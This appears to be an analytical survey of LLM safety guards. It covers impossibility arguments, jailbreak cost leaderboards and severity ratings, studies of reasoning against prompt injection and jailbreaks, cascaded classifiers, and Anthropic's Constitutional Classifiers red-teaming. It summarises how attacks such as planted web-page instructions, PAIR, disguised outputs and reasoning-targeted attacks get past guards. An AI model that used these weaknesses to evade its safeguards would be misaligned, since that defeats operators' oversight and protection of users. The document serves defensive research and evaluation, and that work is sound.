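Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the proof. The unprovable statement is about the length of a program, and a guard can recognise a request for a weapon without determining that length. The same four steps would work if $x$ were a soup recipe, but they wouldn't show that some soup recipes are impossible to recognise.

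Another problem is that the preprint defines the forbidden set as the prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". The system therefore already blocks every prompt in the proof, so the proof can't produce one that gets through. An infinite number of forbidden prompts isn't an obstacle in itself either, since a rule against one word blocks infinitely many texts.

The claim about finite guardrails is also false as stated. A guard with the single rule "block everything" is finite, and no prompt gets past it. Such a guard is useless because it also blocks harmless prompts, so a correct theorem has to include a condition on false alarms.

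*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no guardrail deciding which programs an AI agent may run on a computer can be both "sound" and "complete". A sound guardrail blocks every dangerous program, and a complete one blocks only dangerous programs. A guardrail with both properties would correctly sort every program into dangerous and harmless, and the paper shows that no algorithm can do this. It also proves that a finite blacklist of programs can't be sound, because there are infinitely many dangerous ones.

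This argument holds up better, but an operator can still choose which kind of error to accept. It is about programs, whose behaviour has a precise mathematical definition, so it doesn't directly apply to a chat policy, where people decide what counts as harmful.

Vassilev also gives a version of the proof for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would in principle be a perfect guard. But nobody could write that list, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ prompts of just 20 tokens.

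The finite proof also has a gap. In one of its two cases, $T(x)$ is false for every forbidden prompt, and Vassilev counts the checker's failure to verify it as support for the theorem. But proving the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify, and a checker is right to reject a false one.

The conclusion may still be right about today's guards. Vassilev also argues informally that people can express the same intention in countless ambiguous ways, and this is more convincing than the proof. The results from adaptive tests are better evidence than either argument.

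### Finding a bypass costs money

Even a valid proof that a bypass exists wouldn't show how long it takes to find one. A lock with a billion combinations has one that opens it, but a thief who tries them in random order, one per second, needs about 16 years on average. If each attempt on a guard costs $k$ dollars and succeeds with independent probability $q$, the expected cost of a bypass is $k/q$, and the proof would show only that $q$ isn't zero.

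NIST's announcement makes a similar point. The proof doesn't show how to find exploits, and Vassilev's stated goal is to make finding new ones cost more than attackers can afford. He recommends that organisations keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage from successful attacks. This advice is sensible whether or not the proof is valid.

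The cost of an attack can vary greatly between systems. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a test that ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four leading models. The test looked for universal jailbreaks, which FAR.AI defines as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons.

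| Model | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Found by random search | Found with expert guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | about $58 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about $278 | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | 0 | 0 |

With expert guidance, half as many attacks produced many more jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini, so the rate at which attacks slip through depends on the attacker as well as the system.

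Finding no successful attack among 1,000 randomly assembled ones doesn't rule out success rates much below 0.3% on a model, because at that rate all 1,000 would fail about 5% of the time. The attacks also came from publicly documented techniques, and someone with a new one could find a bypass for less. A model's own training to refuse also contributes to the result, so the test doesn't measure the guard alone.

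Attacks can also become harder after a jailbreak is discovered. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. If researchers keep a discovery to themselves, an attacker who finds the same jailbreak can go on using it.

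### Rating the jailbreaks that people find

Worst-case error counts every bypass equally, whether it produces a mild insult or working malware. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a draft system for rating jailbreaks by severity and likelihood. It covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3:

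| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Similar to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for two or more unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs steering by an expert | A novice can run it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

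The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The Forum adds the results to give a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits how far the other scores can move the rating, so a jailbreak that anyone can use matters little if it gives attackers only what they could get elsewhere.

Ease of discovery comes closest to measuring the effort of finding a jailbreak, which the impossibility proofs leave out. The score can change overnight, because a jailbreak that took a specialist months to find may score 3 once someone publishes it. The system also rates only known jailbreaks, so a model with no rated jailbreaks may be very robust or may have had few testers.

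Business Standard reports that the Forum will test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and accept comments until 21 December 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum advises against relying on the ratings in the meantime.

Anthropic published a similar draft earlier in 2026, with five levels from informational to critical. Assessors add up four scores to get a minimum level, which they can raise if, for instance, a jailbreak has no quick fix, but cannot lower. Both drafts measure capability gain against the tools available at the time, so a rating can fall without any change to the model or its guard. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have been rated severe. Today it would get the lowest rating, because every security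 scanner already detects the flaw.

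## Whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to fool

A disguised request usually still contains signs of what the user wants, because the target model has to understand the request to carry it out. A model that reasons before answering has more chances to notice those signs and recall the rule that applies than one that answers immediately. If each step of reasoning had an independent 5% chance of exposing the disguise, ten steps would expose it about 40% of the time and fifty steps about 92%.

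Later reasoning steps depend on earlier ones, so a model that accepts a cover story at the start may build the rest of its reasoning on it. Some rationales also only restate a verdict the model reached early. Longer reasoning could therefore help a lot or hardly at all. Researchers have tested this mostly on models that answer requests, not on guard models.

### OpenAI's experiments on o1-preview and o1-mini

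The usual way to make a model harder to fool is adversarial training, which minimises the model's loss on the worst version of each input:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{t \in \mathcal{T}}\ \mathcal{L}(f(t(x)),\, y)\Big]$$

Developers have to know in advance which changes an attacker might make to an input without changing its correct label, and attackers keep finding changes that developers did not anticipate. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to fool without a list of these changes.

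Researchers ran two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, at different levels of reasoning effort, without training them against the attacks. They also varied the attacker's resources, such as the length of the prompt or the number of attempts. Most of the tasks had clear right answers. In one group of tasks, the model was told to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker won if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or seven times the correct number. In another group, the model answered a factual question using a web page that contained planted instructions.

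On the maths problems, for any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model did more reasoning. It also reached zero in most of the web-page tests. In a few cases it rose first, probably because the attack asked for seven times the right answer, which takes some reasoning to work out.

More reasoning had mixed results on harmful requests. It helped against a fixed suite of 35 jailbreaks, but an automated attacker that could revise its request up to 25 times succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous policies. The attacker often removed the harmful intent from a request that also has legitimate uses, and the model's policy may have allowed the answer. That is a fair defence of the model, but someone who wanted the information would still have got it.

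Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing its reasoning level. They looked for 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | Average attempts per success | Implied success rate per attempt | Prompts from other levels that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 11.0 | 9% | 36% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 6% | 30% |
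| 3 | 15.6 | 6% | 21% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 6% | 20% |
| 5 (highest) | 22.6 | 4% | 19% |

The implied rate is one divided by the average number of attempts, which assumes that attempts are independent. Halving the success rate is useful, but the result is still far above the near-zero rates on maths problems. The averages are rough because each level has only 20 successes, and the three middle levels barely differ. The last column doesn't compare the levels on equal terms, because the lowest level was tested on prompts that had worked against stronger settings, while the highest was tested on prompts that had worked against weaker ones.

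More reasoning didn't help on every input. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of inputs that the model reasoned about longest than on inputs with a typical amount of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues describe some of this long reasoning as unproductive loops. But difficult inputs could cause both long reasoning and mistakes, so the extra reasoning may not have made the attacks succeed. Zaremba and colleagues also found that attackers could sometimes make a model reason less, and that this worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Operators can at least monitor for unusually short reasoning.

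Longer reasoning seems to help against general attacks but not against those that target the reasoning itself. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) reports that a general adaptive attack succeeded 97% of the time against Kimi K2 in standard mode and 42% in thinking mode. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) found that more reasoning effort gave no protection against attacks aimed at reasoning models. A single-pass guard doesn't reliably stop such attacks either. In *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026), five families of these attacks succeeded between 12% and 100% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro guarded by Llama Guard 3.

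### Smaller models and visible reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the length of reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens by making a model answer when it reached the limit and continue if it tried to stop early.

With more reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from about 35%, and protected a secret in its prompt 80% of the time, up from about 60%. Refusals of plainly harmful requests changed little. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every reasoning length. The researchers' prompts told the models not to follow planted instructions, so the models had a clear rule to apply when reasoning. All three tests used fixed sets of prompts, so they don't show how the models would do against an attacker who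 adapts.

These results are based only on the final answer. Some open models and commercial services also show users the reasoning, and Wu, Xiang and colleagues found the opposite trend when they checked the reasoning for forbidden content. For a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning stayed free of planted instructions in about 90% of cases at 100 tokens, but in under 20% at 16,000. On harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20% to 40%.

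The statistical argument is the same as for repeated attempts on a guard. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing something forbidden, whatever came before it, then

$$\Pr[\text{leak within } L \text{ tokens}] \ge 1 - (1-p)^L$$

With $p$ at 0.01%, the chance of a leak is about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. The assumption of a constant minimum risk is doubtful, because a model that has decided to refuse may have almost no chance of leaking afterwards. But longer reasoning can't remove a leak that has already happened, so the overall chance of a leak can only rise or stay level as the reasoning continues.

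How dangerous this is depends on what the attacker wants. Wu, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who plants an instruction usually cares about the final output, so the fall from 90% to 20% matters little in practice. But a secret or a set of weapon instructions is useful to an attacker even if it appears outside the final output.

Hiding the reasoning is only a partial remedy. In a public competition, participants extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Hidden reasoning can also have visible effects if the model uses software tools while it reasons. In a simulation of this, one of Microsoft's Phi models avoided unsafe tool calls 100% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning but about 87% of the time with 8,000, though with only 100 tokens it may have had little opportunity to call a tool.

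### Why training data may limit the benefit

Reasoning helped OpenAI's models much less with altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that attacks on a version of o1 with vision succeeded 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time at the highest reasoning level tested. They propose that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data, because a model has to understand an input before it can apply a rule to it.

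To test this, they took three related vision-language models with different amounts of training on altered images. They added a defensive instruction to the prompt and repeated it up to five times, which is a crude way of adding computation and involves no written reasoning. An attacker with full access to the model then changed the image step by step, up to 100 steps. These are average numbers of steps before the attack succeeded, over 12 tasks with large permitted changes:

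| Model | Training on altered images | No instruction | Instruction repeated five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The model with the most relevant training gained by far the most. When the researchers limited the attacker to smaller changes, keeping the images closer to ordinary ones, the lightly trained model's average rose from 18.8 to 27.2 steps. This also fits the hypothesis, but each average has a standard error of about 7 steps.

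A second test used written reasoning on 200 altered images from an existing collection. Reasoning raised accuracy by 11 points for the heavily trained model, 9.5 for the lightly trained one and 6.5 for the untrained one. McDonald and colleagues report a significant benefit only for the first two, but the gap between 9.5 and 6.5 points is six images. Their evidence is clearer for a larger reasoning model, InternVL 3.5, which benefited substantially from thousands of tokens of reasoning only after they had trained its image encoder on altered images. However, the versions that were already most accurate on altered images gained less from further reasoning, perhaps because training had left them little room to improve. Relevant training may therefore be necessary for a substantial benefit without always increasing it.

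In one example, the untrained model described an altered picture of a waterbird as a person swimming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had to classify the picture from that description alone, and chose "seashore" at both low and high reasoning effort. More reasoning didn't help because the description lacked the information Claude needed.

If the same is true of text, a guard trained on narrow data will benefit least from a long rationale on the inputs where it most needs help. A guard trained on many role-play prompts and many requests about weapons might recognise a new combination of the two. But if it handles the language of a request poorly, its reasoning will start from a misreading. This extrapolates from image attacks, and "components" of an input is a vague term. Without a way to measure how close an attack's components are to the training data, it is easier to explain a result afterwards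 than to predict it.

### Training a model to reason from safety guidelines

The OpenAI and open-model studies lengthened the reasoning of models that were already trained. In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (ICML 2025), Wang, Qin and colleagues instead trained target models to reason about safety. They compared this with refusal training, which teaches a model to answer harmful requests with a short refusal. Both methods used the same 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 ordinary ones.

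GPT-4o wrote the reasoning by following guidelines that told it to consider several approaches, reflect on its progress and score the safety of each step from 0 to 1. The researchers kept only responses that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal. They then removed the guidelines from the prompts before training, so that the model would learn to reason this way unprompted. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3.1 models:

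| Attack | 8B, refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Four unfamiliar attack sets, average | 61.4% | 16.3% | 69.1% | 15.3% |
| PAIR, an adaptive attack | 96% | 68% | 94% | 58% |
| PAIR, with an added guideline | 96% | 14% | 84% | 4% |

Refusal training was nearly enough for direct requests but failed on most unfamiliar ones, where reasoning made a large difference. Reasoning helped less against PAIR, which still succeeded against both reasoning models more than half the time. The last row shows much better results, but the researchers wrote the added guideline after studying the attacks that had succeeded. An attacker could also study the new guideline's effects.

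*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) shows how much a guard's accuracy can fall when it is attacked again after an update. The guard, LADE, compares requests with a reference set. After the researchers added examples of successful evasions to that set, LADE correctly classified 96% of harmful prompts. When they reran the attack with full access to the updated guard, it correctly classified 48%.

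Wang, Qin and colleagues also argue that refusal-trained models already have the knowledge needed to resist unfamiliar attacks, because attack success fell sharply when a model generated up to 128 answers and the researchers used the best one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if one refusal among the answers is enough to pass, a model that refused at random 5% of the time would pass more than 99% of tests with 128 answers.

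Writing out its reasoning didn't always stop the model from answering harmful requests. One version gave its own reasoning a safety score of 0 and then answered anyway. On a set of jailbreaks shared online, attacks succeeded 30.0% of the time with plain reasoning, barely less than the 31.5% with refusal training. Adding reflection lowered the rate to 11.0%, and requiring the model to base its final answer on the safety score lowered it to 4.5%.

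Methods without written reasoning can also work well. On a different Llama model, the hardest set of attacks succeeded 4% and 2% of the time against two existing methods that change a model's internal representations, compared with 26% against reasoning from guidelines. The researchers suggest combining the approaches.

### What carries over to guards

A target model has to decide whether to help and then write an answer, while a guard only has to judge. Reasoning may help a target model partly by making it check whether a request is allowed, which even a single-pass guard does every time. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) supports this view by training reasoning models to make the safety decision before they start reasoning. Across six models trained this way, the PAIR attack succeeded in 0% to 3.7% of cases,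 compared with 44% to 69% without a defence.

A guard also has to read text written by the attacker. Longer reasoning helped most clearly in tasks where the model had to ignore planted instructions, so it may well help a guard avoid obeying the text it is judging. But deciding whether a request is harmful is closer to the tests in which longer reasoning helped little. A guard with a precise policy might do better than the models in those tests, since ambiguity is one explanation for their results.

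The leakage problem is smaller for guards. A guard's rationale analyses a request instead of answering it, so it should contain fewer dangerous details. Users don't need to see the rationale, so an operator can hide it completely, though not from an attacker who downloads the guard. LR-Guard, the guard from Islam and colleagues that reasons through learned tokens, produces no written rationale that could leak unless the operator asks for one.

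*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) provides a more direct test, using general-purpose Gemini, Claude and GPT models as guards to detect prompt attacks, with thinking on and off. Every model had a higher F1 with thinking off. Thinking was limited to a budget of 1,024 tokens or a low effort setting, so longer reasoning could still have helped.

### Tests of reasoning guards from 2026

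None of the adaptive tests found from 2026 compares a reasoning guard with a single-pass guard built on the same base model. Such a comparison would also need to use the same training examples, false-positive rate and attacker resources for both guards. The survey that tested GuardReasoner and WildGuard against an adaptive conversation attack doesn't provide this comparison, because the two guards have different base models.

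In *Reflect-Guard*, Lin, You and colleagues (2026) kept the base model the same but tested it only on fixed prompts. They trained Llama Guard 3 on 1,000 examples to write a short reflection before its verdict. On adversarial prompts from the WildGuard test set, its recall rose from 51.3% to 92.1%. The reported precision implies that the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts in that group also rose, from about 7% to 28%. More than three quarters of the training examples were harmful, so the guard may partly have learned to flag more prompts, whether harmful or not.

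The paper's error analysis also suggests that most of the gain came from fine-tuning. Over the whole test set, the reported counts imply that a version fine-tuned without relying on the reflection caught at least 147 harmful prompts that the original guard missed. The reflecting guard caught 29 that both other versions missed, but it missed 25 that at least one of them caught. In many of its misses, the reflection classified the request as educational or benign, so the disguise had worked on the reasoning too.

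How a model reasons may matter more than whether it does. *CourtGuard* (2026) tested guards on fixed prompts produced by nine attack methods. With ordinary reasoning, gpt-oss-20b had a perfect F1 on one set but only 0.447 on another. The same model scored 0.914 on the second set when it used CourtGuard's procedure.

*TraceGuard* (2026) comes closer to an adaptive test of reasoning. Its guard checks another model's written reasoning for signs of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into the model. In each of 3,600 runs, an attacker rewrote the reasoning up to 20 times, using the guard's verdicts as feedback. The guard kept its advantage over the undefended models but didn't stop every attack, and its robustness depended on the base model. This tests whether a guard can judge another model's reasoning, not whether the guard's own rationale makes it harder to fool.

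Reasoning also doesn't make up for a lack of training on a particular kind of attack. *WARD* (2026) tested guards on two unfamiliar sets of web pages, some with planted instructions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 40.7% of the attacks in one set and none in the other, while GuardReasoner-VL-7B, a version of GuardReasoner for text and images, caught none in either. GPT-5.4 caught 92.1% and 99.6%. The result for gpt-oss-safeguard depends partly on the policy it received, and GuardReasoner learned to look for harmful content, which a planted instruction may not contain. WARD trains its own guard against an adaptive attacker, a language model that searches for planted instructions that get past the guard's current version. The guard then trains on the ones that succeed.

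## Combining fast classifiers with slow reasoning

Most requests to a chatbot are harmless and easy to classify, so a guard that writes a rationale for each one wastes most of its computation. An operator can instead run a fast classifier on all traffic and send only suspicious cases to a slower guard. Another option is to train a guard that reasons without writing a rationale. Anthropic has tested a two-stage system in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, but neither stage writes a rationale.

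### What a rationale costs on every request

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* estimates the cost of reasoning with a short formula. Let $C(n)$ be the arithmetic that a model does in one pass over an input of $n$ tokens. LeanGuard, the small encoder, makes one pass. A reasoning guard that writes a rationale of $T$ tokens makes one pass for each of them and at least one more for the verdict, so it does at least $(T+1)\,C(n)$. The cost of a pass is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, which gives

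$$\frac{\text{cost of reasoning guard}}{\text{cost of encoder}} \gtrsim (T+1)\cdot\frac{|\theta|}{|\phi|}$$

where $|\theta|$ is the number of parameters in the reasoning guard and $|\phi|$ the number in the encoder. GuardReasoner-1B has 1.24 billion and LeanGuard has 395 million, a ratio of 3.1. With a rationale of 100 tokens, the reasoning guard would cost about 317 times as much. Na describes the difference as two orders of magnitude.

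If a system stores earlier results, the factor $T+1$ becomes $(n+T)/n$, so the gap in computation can shrink to about sixfold. The delay is harder to avoid. In tests by Sai and colleagues, GuardReasoner-8B took about 40 times as long per query as Llama Guard 3, a single-pass guard of the same size.

Na accepts that a rationale can be worth generating if someone has to audit the decision, but suggests generating it only when someone asks.

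### Two stages in sequence

Suppose a first-stage classifier costs 1 unit per request, a second-stage guard costs 50, and the first stage escalates 5% of traffic. The average cost is then

$$c_1 + e\,c_2 = 1 + 0.05 \times 50 = 3.5$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the two stages and $e$ is the share of traffic escalated. Running the slow guard on everything would cost 50, about 14 times as much.

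If the fast first stage escalates 95% of harmful requests and the slow guard flags 90% of those, the system catches $0.95 \times 0.90 = 85.5\%$. The 5% of harmful requests that the first stage doesn't escalate never reach the slow guard, so improving that guard cannot catch them.

The operator can reduce these losses by lowering the first stage's threshold, at a price. The figures here are invented:

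| Traffic escalated | Harmful requests escalated | Average cost | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 1.5 | 72.0% |
| 5% | 95% | 3.5 | 85.5% |
| 20% | 99% | 11.0 | 89.1% |

A first stage can flag far more harmless requests than a guard that blocks requests by itself, because the user still gets an answer if the second stage passes the request. Each escalation uses some of the operator's computing time.

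However, a system with two stages in sequence blocks a request only if both stages flag it, so an attacker has to fool only one and can pick the easier. In defence in depth, by contrast, an attack has to get past every layer. An operator could block anything that either stage flags, but would then have to run the slow guard on every request and accept the false alarms from both stages.

Requiring a second flag before blocking a text may suit a reasoning guard, which tends to give its false alarms scores near 1. In Apple's tests, the fine-tuned guard without reasoning caught 62.6% of unsafe texts at a 5% false-positive rate. With reasoning and a threshold of 0.5, it caught 76.9% and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe texts. If the two modes erred independently, requiring both to flag a text would catch 48% of unsafe texts and block 0.8% of safe ones. By comparison, the guard without reasoning caught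 only 40.0% at a 1% false-positive rate. The modes' errors are surely related, since both use the same model, so both combined rates would probably be higher in practice. Apple's researchers tested the same idea in another form by averaging the two modes' scores.

Average delay also doesn't show how much the wait varies between queries. With Llama Guard 3 as the first stage and GuardReasoner-8B as the second, at the speeds that Sai and colleagues measured, escalating 5% of queries would give an average delay of 331 milliseconds. But 95% of queries would take 111 milliseconds, and the other 5% would take about four and a half seconds. The slower queries would include honest ones from people whose work involves sensitive subjects, such as nurses asking about overdoses.

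### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

In January 2025 Anthropic described a system with two classifiers, one for prompts and one for responses. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained both on synthetic data, starting from a constitution, which is a written list of content to allow and content to block. The allowed content includes explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, and the blocked content includes how to purify restricted chemicals.

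A language model without safety training wrote requests covering the list, then wrote both harmful and harmless answers to each. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples, applied known jailbreak techniques to them, and had a model generate further attacks. They also added ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms. To cover a new kind of harm, they can change the list and generate the data again.

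The output classifier is a language model with an added layer that gives a score after every token. The system stops the response as soon as a score passes the threshold, so users can read an answer while the target model writes it.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered rewards of up to $15,000. They tried to find a universal jailbreak, here meaning one method that could extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent more than 3,000 hours on this, as estimated from usage logs, and nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

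A guard can fail even when its classifier is right. One reported attack seemed to succeed until the researchers found that a fault in the surrounding software had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier raised an alarm.

The early version refused too many requests to be used in a commercial product, so Anthropic trained another, aimed at chemical weapons. On an automated test with jailbreaks excluded from training, the new classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to under 5%. They raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the target model. Only the early version had withstood 3,000 hours of attacks, so no single version had been shown to combine that robustness with moderate increases in refusals and running cost.

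### Judging a response together with its prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in further testing, attackers could get past this design's output classifier because it saw the response without the prompt, and some responses make sense only as answers to a particular question.

Attacks that disguise what the model writes to get past the classifiers also tend to make its answers less reliable. The researchers tested two attacks whose disguises didn't depend on the prompt, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The difference suggests that an attacker could find another method that reduces accuracy less.

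To fix this, Anthropic fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5 into an exchange classifier, a single model that first checks the prompt, then checks the response together with the prompt as the response is generated. It used 50% more compute than the old system, which had a smaller model for checking responses.

To reduce the cost, they built a two-stage version. The first stage was a smaller model that escalated about 10% of traffic to the second, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The smaller model cost about a third as much to run. By the cost formula, the two-stage version costs $1/3 + 0.10 \times 1 = 0.43$ times as much as running the larger classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that cost, the same share Cunningham and colleagues report.

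The two-stage version used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The updated Haiku classifier accounted for a factor of 3, and the cascade accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.8. If the first stage uses a third as much compute as the second, a cascade can't save more than a factor of three, however little it escalates, so larger savings require a first stage that uses much less compute.

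### Reading the target model's activations

A linear probe on the target model's activations costs almost nothing because it reuses work that the model has already done. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the model computes for every token. The probe multiplies them by learned weights and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations.

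Training the probe raises a difficulty, because the labels describe whole exchanges and the probe has to give a score at every token. Many harmful exchanges open with harmless text, and ordinary training would push the probe's scores up there too. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this. They averaged the probe's logits over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't set off an alarm, and they gave each position in the text a weight in the training loss:

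$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

The symbol $\bar{z}_t$ is the averaged logit, and $\tau$, which is set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. If the averaged logits at three positions are −3, −3 and 3, the third position gets 99.5% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss includes almost no penalty for the low scores at the start. If the exchange is harmless, nearly all of the loss comes from the single false alarm. This suits a system in which one alarm ends the response.

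The researchers tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 using about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. About 1.4% of attacks got past the probe. When every threshold was set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe did better than the smaller of the two separate classifiers and nearly matched the one based on Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

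Averaging the probe's logits with those of the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone. It also worked better than averaging two separate classifiers, probably because the probe ranks attacks somewhat differently from a separate model and so makes different mistakes. The researchers chose the averaging weights on the test set, which could inflate the result, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

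A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so Anthropic has to train a new one for each target model. Probes therefore lack one of the usual advantages of a separate guard, which an operator can move from one target model to another. A company that uses a model through a paid API normally can't see its activations, so it can't run a probe on them.

### The production system and its attackers

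In the final system, a probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, the system runs the Haiku 4.5 classifier and combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For example, if the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined logit is −0.25. This lowers the score from 0.88 for the probe alone to 0.44. The classifier can thus correct the probe's false alarms, but it doesn't run on exchanges that the probe passed.

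Anthropic evaluated the system on real traffic in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which scored requests without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of requests, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, which it would have refused in a live deployment.

Red-teamers also attacked each design. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it extracts answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The table lists each design's compute use relative to the old design, which Anthropic rebuilt for the comparison.

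| System | Relative cost | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The cost saving is large because the updated Haiku classifier runs on only 5.5% of traffic. Running it on everything would cost about 50 on this scale, and 5.5% of that is 2.75, close to the reported 3.5. If the old design still added about 23.7% to the cost of the target model, the new one would add less than 1%.

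Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper, but their rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%. Two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Most of the drop from 0.38% must therefore come from changes other than the new design, perhaps in thresholds or training data.

The final system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but the counts are small, with one in 198,000 attempts compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. If the two systems were equally easy to attack, the final system would have at most one of their 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The evidence that judging prompts and responses together helps is stronger. The three systems that do so had 8 vulnerabilities together in 993,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce a gap that large from the old design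 less than 5% of the time.

The conditions also changed between tests. For the two later systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave attackers sample questions with marking schemes. These materials probably made attacks easier, which counts in favour of the later systems. However, the systems protected different Claude models.

Nobody in the final test found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got answers to all eight questions at half the detail, in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody in the reward programme found one for the two-classifier system either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. One group's failure to find a universal jailbreak, even if the group is well paid, therefore doesn't rule out success by more skilled attackers.

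This is still much stronger evidence than most guards have, because people with money at stake revised their attacks against the actual system. A low reported failure rate is weaker evidence, since most of the 12 defences that adaptive attackers broke in October 2025 had originally reported rates near zero. Anthropic's classifiers all score a text directly, without writing a rationale, and the first stage of the best system is only a weighted sum.

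Anthropic's comparison doesn't include a reasoning guard, so the result doesn't show that one would do worse in the same position. The task also favours classifiers, because the constitution covers a narrow set of weapons topics and Anthropic can generate as much training data on them as it needs. An operator with a new policy and few examples has more reason to use a guard such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads the policy at run time.

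### Reasoning monitors at OpenAI

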